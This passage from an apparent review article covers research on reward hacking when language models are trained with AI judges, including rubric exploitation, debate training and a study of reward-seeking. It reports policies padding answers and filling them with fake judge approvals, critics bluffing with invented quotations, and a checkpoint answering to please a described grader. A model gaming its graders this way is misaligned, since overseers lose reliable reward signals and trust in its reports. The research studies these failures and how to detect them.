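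A panel of three models from different families, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers with the same rubrics to provide a reference standard. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated how much of this new credit the whole panel rejected:

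exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 13, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

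The problem also occurred with larger policies. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rise in the rate is more informative than its level. A criterion that fails at one check and passes at the next counts as newly credited even if the change is random, so a policy that had learned nothing would still have a rate above zero. The rate can also rise because the policy is running out of real improvements. That seems to have happened here, since the panel's score for the medical policy under the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

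Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may actually be errors by the panel. On answers that medical experts had marked, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. It scored 80.2 out of 100, while the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 marked responses to 1,000 of these conversations, and the untrained policy scored 0.214. Training against the weak judge raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, so the differences could reflect chance variation between runs.

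### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. An example would be an answer that mentions the growth in plasma volume but never compares it with red cell mass. In 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it hadn't stated, perhaps by inferring the dilution from context. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

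The judge's instructions already required it to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently just wrote more text that came close to meeting the criteria, without using a distinctive trick like the refusals in the Meta study or the empty replies in mathematics.

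### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

The panel needs verdicts from three expensive models at every check, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that uses only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they measured how probable the policy found each answer with and without the rubric in view:

self-internalization gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

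The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write if it could see it. Answers written with the rubric in view are a good target, because even the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, and only 0.25 when it could not.

In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, so it did not indicate when to stop. But the measure compares the policy with the rubric, so it cannot detect anything the rubric omits.

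### What the rubrics left out

Omissions from the rubrics mattered even with the strong judge. On 500 medical prompts, the panel models preferred the trained policy to the untrained one 85.8% of the time when they marked with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy 78.4% of the time when they compared the answers without a rubric. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy had changed.

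| Quality rated without a rubric | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the policy's success on the inclusion criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the criteria for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers can grow longer even if the judge has no verbosity bias, because each added sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but they can't list every way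 an answer might mislead or ramble.

The comparison without a rubric was also biased, in this case against long answers. Its instructions told the judges to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness depended on the number of errors rather than the error rate, so an answer nearly three times as long would score lower at the same error rate. Answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was not higher. The evidence of harm is therefore stronger for padding than for reduced accuracy.

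On HealthBench, where criteria about errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight, the trained policy's overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Training with a stronger judge also made the drop in ratings smaller. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

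### Criteria that reward a false claim

A rubric can also contain a criterion that is wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence supplied with the task contains no trials of preventing infection and no such probability, so an honest answer has to explain that the figure is unavailable. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no chance of benefit. An answer with that figure scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

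Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics for 150 unanswerable tasks. Claude Opus 5 then tried to write a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as an honest one. It succeeded against 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 itself and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with the other models in between. On 45 especially hard tasks, its lowest success rate against any model's rubrics was 36%. It failed on all 45 tasks when the rubrics were based on a prepared list of the claims that the evidence did and did not permit.

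A general instruction to reward faithfulness to the evidence reduced the share of exploitable rubrics on the hard tasks for all three models tested, but only to between 22% and 49%. The share also depends heavily on which model classifies answers as dishonest. Three classifying models gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76% on the same 45 rubrics and attacks. The tasks were designed as traps, so these figures do not estimate how often ordinary rubrics fail. The attacker was also a model that could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training receives only its rewards.

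### One rule among 57

The length of a list can change how a judge applies each item. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this with 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Six judges examined 500 conversations, first with one rule at a time and then with all 57 together. Depending on the judge, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings. The judges were almost always more lenient when given the whole list.

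In one conversation, a model told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked this as breaking the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but marked no violations when given all 57 rules. The largest shifts often concerned style, such as being concise or warm, but all six judges also became more lenient about a rule against pursuing unassigned goals.

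The leniency may sometimes be right. Liao and colleagues describe another conversation in which a user who felt "buzzed" asked about taking over from a much drunker driver, and the model urged the user to do it. gpt-oss-120b found a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, but with the full list it concluded that the advice encouraged safety. People also interpret rules in light of one another, but legislators usually state which rule takes priority, whereas here the judge decides this implicitly.

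Liao and colleagues compare a judge's verdict on a whole list of rules with its rulings on each rule alone. Breaking any rule counts as breaking the list, so they call the judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the list differs from the one its separate rulings imply. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Some of that growth would occur without any leniency. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time when it saw a rule alone, 57 independent rulings would include at least one false report in about 44% of conversations. The shifts on individual rules are better evidence that the list changes the judge's standard.

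The wording of a rule in a written constitution therefore does not determine how strictly a judge will enforce it. Adding rules about tone could weaken the enforcement of a safety rule, even if the developers meant the safety rule to be absolute. Training on one rule at a time avoids this problem, but it holds the policy to a stricter standard than the same judge would apply when marking against the whole document. Liao and colleagues did not train a policy, so the size of the effect on behaviour is unknown. The effect may also be smaller for concrete criteria, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that marking each medical criterion separately changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

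Making the judge rule on every item before giving an overall verdict reduced inconsistency in three judges and increased it in two. Training worked better. When Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma-4-31B for overall verdicts that matched its earlier separate rulings, its inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. They note that a developer could equally train the separate rulings to match the overall verdict, so consistency alone does not show which standard is correct.

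Automatically revising the rules to state which took priority and where exceptions applied also helped. Two revised versions removed the inconsistency in 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations and introduced it in 4.0%.

### Planted biases and early detection

To plant a bias, Wang and colleagues added 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on the total, and recorded the ordinary score separately to use as the gold-standard check.

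The researchers suspected that a policy finds a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tends to appear in good answers. To test this, they divided the odds of finding the feature in a good answer by the odds of finding it in any other answer over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. The table covers the six runs, out of eight, in which the policy exploited the bonus.

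| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical advice | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical advice | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Hacking generally began later when the ratio was lower. This may be because a feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common while the policy is still learning the task, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this cause, but the pattern would make length an especially easy bias to discover under a rubric of mostly inclusion criteria.

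The hacking made the policy worse. Ordinary training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard scores did not reflect some of the harm. Training on the instruction task with the same bonus lowered the policy's score on a strict test of instruction following from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5.

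Wang and colleagues then built an agent that used the training logs to find when hacking began. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, proposed a feature that the policy might be exploiting, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when it began to spread. The better of two versions detected all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. Each run contained a single strong bias, so the agent has not been tested on the mixture of weaker biases in an ordinary judge.

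### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tries to prevent reward hacking by changing which criteria count. At each training step, it removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from those that remain. It uses the same reduced list for every answer in a group so that GRPO can compare their rewards fairly.

The method mainly adds noise, especially to the scores of answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on one criterion, while another leads by one point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of staying, both leads average two points. But the first lead is either four or zero, with a standard deviation of two, while the second has a standard deviation of one. In theory, a trick that satisfies one criterion therefore spreads more slowly than a broad improvement.

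The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold check, on tests that differed from the training prompts. The table gives gold scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Subject | Criteria removed | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
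| Science | about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of the criteria removed. A developer who could run regular gold checks would do better to stop at the peak, since the ordinary policy's best science score was ten points above the dropout policy's later average. Dropout is more useful when nobody knows where the peak is.

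Removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than removing none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group did even worse, averaging 27.0% late in training. This may be because the weighting put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick after the other is removed. If each is removed independently at a 50% rate, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Removing them together raises this to half, and doing so improved gold scores in both subjects at all three model sizes. None of these variants can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

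### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding criteria that a rubric is missing. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in a draft rubric. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In the paper's example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia earns full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

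On nine sets of paired answers, rubrics from RubricArmor gave the better answer the higher score 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics written in a single attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of producing an actual answer. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

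The researchers then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts, using rubrics from each of five methods. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, including every measure that corrected for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. GPT-4.1 judged only the finished policies, and the researchers did not track a gold score against the reward during training. The repairs also depend on a model recognizing each defect, so any defect it misses stays in the rubric.

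## Training with a critic that argues against the answer

RubricArmor tests a rubric for weaknesses before training starts, so it can't address a trick that the policy discovers later. Debate uses a critic throughout training. One model proposes an answer, another argues against it, and a judge reads both before deciding. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for a limited judge to supervise stronger models. They assumed that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

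In August 2026, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment on whether debate reduces reward hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so for most of the run a weaker model was grading a stronger one.

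### Rewards for the solver and the critic

A single policy plays both roles. With one prompt, it writes a solution. With another, it reads a finished solution and writes a critique. In each role it first reasons privately, and neither the judge nor the other player sees that reasoning. The judge then decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. It votes eight times, and the solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, while the critic gets the remainder. With six votes for the solver and two against:

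solver's reward = 6/8 = 0.75

critic's reward = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25

Suppose the solution is wrong, and a sharper critique changes four of the six favourable votes. The solver then gets 0.25 and the critic 0.75. A trick that fooled the judge when there was no critique is no longer worthwhile, because the policy can now earn reward by exposing it. But the rewards do not depend on whether the solution is correct, so a critic that persuades the judge to reject a correct solution earns just as much.

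For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it and continues each to a verdict. To train the critic, it compares several critiques of the same solution. To train the solver, it compares several solutions, each paired with a critique. Because the program picks the turn at random, roughly half of each batch trains the solver.

After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the strongest case regardless of the truth. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver learns to write correct solutions.

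### The same policy without a critic

For comparison, the team trained the policy on the judge's verdicts alone, and the reward rose while accuracy fell. To see how well the judge was telling right answers from wrong ones, the researchers tracked its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

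Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is about 0.61. If it later accepts 68 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95, but the MCC falls to about 0.15. The MCC also falls when a judge starts to reject correct solutions, so it can be used to detect when a critic misleads the judge as well as when a solver does. Brown-Cohen and Kenton define reward hacking in their experiment as a falling MCC, and the MCC fell steadily when there was no critic.

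The policy's main trick was to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments when the run was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. The eighth letter has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the letters that remain. The policy answered 2⁷ = 128, one order for each set of the first seven letters that might be left. It assumed that the ninth letter always remained and came first, but the secretary might have typed it before lunch, or it might arrive after lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, the ninth can come before, between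 or after them, or be finished already, which gives k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over every set of remaining letters gives 704. The policy included remarks in its answer that it attributed to the critic and the judge, all approving its logic, and the judge accepted the answer.

Tricks like this seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The gap in reward between training and held-out problems was much larger when the reward came from the answer key than when it came from the judge, and this difference grew when the team trained on only a fifth of the problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy tricks that it uses everywhere.

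### Accuracy with a critic

The table gives the peak accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

The answer key serves as an approximate upper limit. The share of the gap that debate closed is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is uncertain because the team trained only once with the answer key, compared with three times with the judge alone and four times with debate. If the answer-key peak were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, debate would have closed about 66% of the gap. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate peaks higher than the judge alone, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

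Comparing peak accuracies also makes the judge without a critic look better than it is. The team could find each peak only because it had an answer key. A developer without an answer key would see the reward still rising, have no reason to stop, and train the policy well past its peak. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so stopping late did little harm. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this stability more important in practice than the two-point gain.

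Some of this stability may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy had probably moved less from its starting point after the same number of steps. Based on the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues, slower training would delay the decline but not raise the peak.

The solver appears to have stopped improving. A win rate can stay flat while both players get better, so the researchers matched solvers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. The critic made clear progress only in the first quarter of the run, and the solver only until about 40% of the way through, when accuracy also levelled off.

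Some of the critic's objections were valid. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower bound for one quantity, assumed that the quantity could reach it, and calculated its answer from there. In under 100 words, the critic pointed out that an equation that needed three positive roots would have only one real root at that value. The judge checked the objection and rejected the solution. In another debate, the solution was correct, but the critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim.

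The critic's default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because conceding earned no reward. It behaved the same way when prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Rewards also overrode the solver's instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to a similar peak as before. They call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

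### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, so it could seldom solve a problem itself. The policy hacked this judge sooner than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the judge's decline, and letting the solver reply to the critique in a third turn slowed it further. Training with the weakened judge and this rebuttal produced a policy nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. In preliminary tests, rebuttals did not help the standard judge, probably because its verdicts were already reliable.

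The arguments were poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution or false claims that the solver had misread the question. The solver answered with capital letters, bold type and accusations. Even so, the solver's reply could expose an empty objection. In one debate, the critic found no error and only urged the judge to examine a derivative closely. The solver replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

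### Remedies that failed

Brown-Cohen and Kenton also tried two remedies without a critic. In the first, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, in the hope that a correct solution would expose the flaws in a wrong one. The policy hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the second, the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics.

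In preliminary runs, versions of debate that allowed draws or used a frozen model as the critic performed similarly to or worse than the judge alone. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

Training a critic to be both persuasive and truthful proved difficult. In a separate experiment, the team used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic became reasonably good at labelling solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict, possibly because the judge's votes were too noisy or its initial verdicts too hard to change.

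### Word limits on the critic

In all the successful debate runs, Brown-Cohen and Kenton limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted more reward the further a critique went over. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic exploited the judge's verbosity bias. Its critiques grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think that players in debate training will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

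The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing its argument, while the solver has to prepare for any possible objection. Some advantage is useful because it forces the solver to write a very convincing solution. But if the critic wins every time, correct and wrong solutions both get zero reward, so the solver learns nothing.

Short critiques could still be manipulative, with bold type, capitals, and demands that the judge recognize a catastrophic flaw. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

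A word limit also restricts valid criticism. A hundred words were enough to show that one value in a calculation was impossible, but they might not be enough to explain an error that depends on several earlier steps, or to show that a long research report misreads its evidence. A limit is therefore likely to do more harm as the work gets more complex, which is when a weak judge most needs help. Choosing the limit is also harder without an answer key, because a developer can see from the rewards that a critic is winning nearly every debate, but not that the limit is too tight for important objections.

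### When the critic exploited the judge

In a 2026 experiment similar to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's, Wells and colleagues also trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to write harsh, baseless attacks, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

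The solver could keep improving because the judge's verdicts still carried some information. Suppose the critic's arguments lead a judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. A developer who cares only about the solver might tolerate such a judge, though a slightly more persuasive critic could get every solution rejected.

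Several differences in design could explain why the two teams saw such different behaviour from the judge:

- Wells and colleagues capped each turn at 768 tokens, which allows a critique several times longer than DeepMind's limits did.
- Their policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, could already solve most of the problems and recognize most wrong solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. Some of the solver's improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within the restriction.
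- In their four-turn version the critic had the last word, whereas in DeepMind's three-turn version the solver did.

The experiments also differed in their models and training methods, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. Critique length is the best-supported candidate, because DeepMind's own critic overwhelmed the judge when its critiques had no length limit.

A more elaborate form of debate failed with very small models. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained one model to break a claim into smaller claims and another to estimate the probability that each was true, with a stronger model checking the last claim in the chain. Either the first model learned to exploit the second's weaknesses, or the two settled into uninformative exchanges. The starting model had one billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about debate between capable models.

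### When a critique helps the judge

Earlier experiments mostly tested whether debate helps a judge choose between given answers, with mixed results. Tests in 2022 with human debaters, on questions about long passages, found no significant benefit. Khan and colleagues reported gains with language models in 2024, but their debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. A study led by Kenton the same year found weaker effects when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

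Attempts to train debaters also gave inconsistent results. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* did not show a significant gain in judge accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found one in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They assigned each debater an answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time, so their experiment could not show whether a policy would learn to propose better answers.

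Studies of debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer and no opponent replies. A gullible judge can make consultancy look worse than it is. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time, but debate kept its advantage when Arnesen and colleagues later used a better-calibrated judge.

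*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate and consultancy on programming and logic problems without training any model. The critic could agree with the solution. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by accepting every solution. In one setting, a judge that always agreed with the consultant was right 60.8% of the time but had a macro-F1 of 0.378.

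In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 when it saw only the solution, as in ordinary AI feedback, and when it also saw the critic's opening statement.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution only | With critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
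| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The critique raised the score by about 7 to 19 points in four of the eight settings and changed it by less than 3 points in the others. Elasky and colleagues count gpt-oss on mathematics as a fifth success because they compare debate with full consultancy, in which the solver also defends its answer at length. That defence made the gpt-oss judge worse, so debate offset a decline that ordinary AI feedback would not have caused.

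In the programming and logic tests, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the three pairings where it helped, debate lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions. Neither condition held for the gpt-oss judge. Its critic was no better at recognizing wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had verified the solution itself fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

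A judge that benefits from a critic may still depend heavily on it. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference arises because cases that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. That does little harm while the critic is free to agree with correct solutions, but a critic rewarded only for rejections would have a strong incentive to mislead the judge into rejecting them.

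The need for a better critic may also explain why studies disagree about whether the critic needs training. DeepMind's frozen critics did not help, but Gould and colleagues (2026) found that adding a critic improved accuracy and that optimizing the critic added little. They selected the best of many sampled solutions and critiques instead of training a model, and their main critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was probably much more capable than the judge from the start. DeepMind's policy began at about the judge's level, so its critic may have needed training to become more capable than the judge.

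Rebuttals had no measurable benefit in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, even with the weakest judges. The untrained critics in those tests may have bluffed less than DeepMind's trained critic, leaving less for a rebuttal to correct.

### Final answers and related models

The evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking comes from mathematics problems with a single correct answer. This could make debate look better than it would elsewhere, because a judge can check a disputed calculation but can't check a disputed opinion about an essay in the same way. But the task may have been unusually hard in one way, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right rather than whether the reasoning was sound. A faulty step found by the critic didn't prove the answer wrong, so the judge might still have to work out the correct answer itself.

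DeepMind's policy and judge were both Gemini models, and Elasky and colleagues only paired models from the same family. Related models may understand each other's arguments more easily, but they may also miss the same errors. If neither the critic nor the judge can detect a flaw, debate does not protect against it. Zhou's results suggest that mixing families would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

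For tasks with no answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training smaller models by debate and using a more powerful judge's verdicts as ground truth. Liu and colleagues showed in their essay experiments that such a judge can also be fooled.

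## Models that act on what they believe the grader rewards

DeepMind's policy learned to fill its solutions with remarks that impersonated the judge. It could have learned this without any concept of a judge, because GRPO reinforces whatever text scores well, including a trick the policy produces by chance. A more capable policy could arrive at the same trick by reasoning that its answer will be scored, working out what the grader rewards, and writing accordingly.

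*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader may be a language model or an ordinary program, such as a set of unit tests that run code and check the results.

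### The same answer for a different reason

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Meinke (2026), who supervised the study, gives an example of each combination in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

| | Behaves as intended | Earns reward in an unintended way |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reason about the grader | A model solves a coding task | A boat in a racing game spins in place to collect points |
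| Acts on what it expects the grader to reward | A model does not rig the unit tests, because a grader would probably notice | A model rigs the unit tests, because it expects a higher score |

A model that leaves the tests alone only because it expects the grader to penalize changes to them is the hardest to identify. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, this model writes the same code as one that aims to do what the developer wants. Both get the same reward, so training does not favour either. The usual remedy for a policy that has learned the wrong rule is to add tasks on which that rule scores badly, but this fails if the policy also predicts the grader correctly on the new tasks.

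The two models behave differently when the grader is mistaken, absent, or no longer able to influence them. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

Safety tests also have graders, so a reward-seeking model may do well on them and still behave badly elsewhere. Training against the bad behaviour may teach the model only what developers reward in that setting.

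### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Reading a model's written reasoning does not catch every case of reward-seeking. On tests designed to provoke this behavior, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final action targeted the grader in 39–42%. The reasoning also often does not lead clearly to the action that follows.

Stating a grader's preference in the prompt also works poorly, because a capable model may suspect a test. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward this, so its answer looked loyal to users even though it was meant to please graders.

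Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before they tested it. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if some claim were true. Their main experiments used neutral choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a for-loop or with a one-line "comprehension". The procedure had four steps:

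1. The researchers described a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another in which OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in all.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

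The study measures reward-seeking by the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and leadership does not − rate of comprehensions when leadership prefers them and the grader does not

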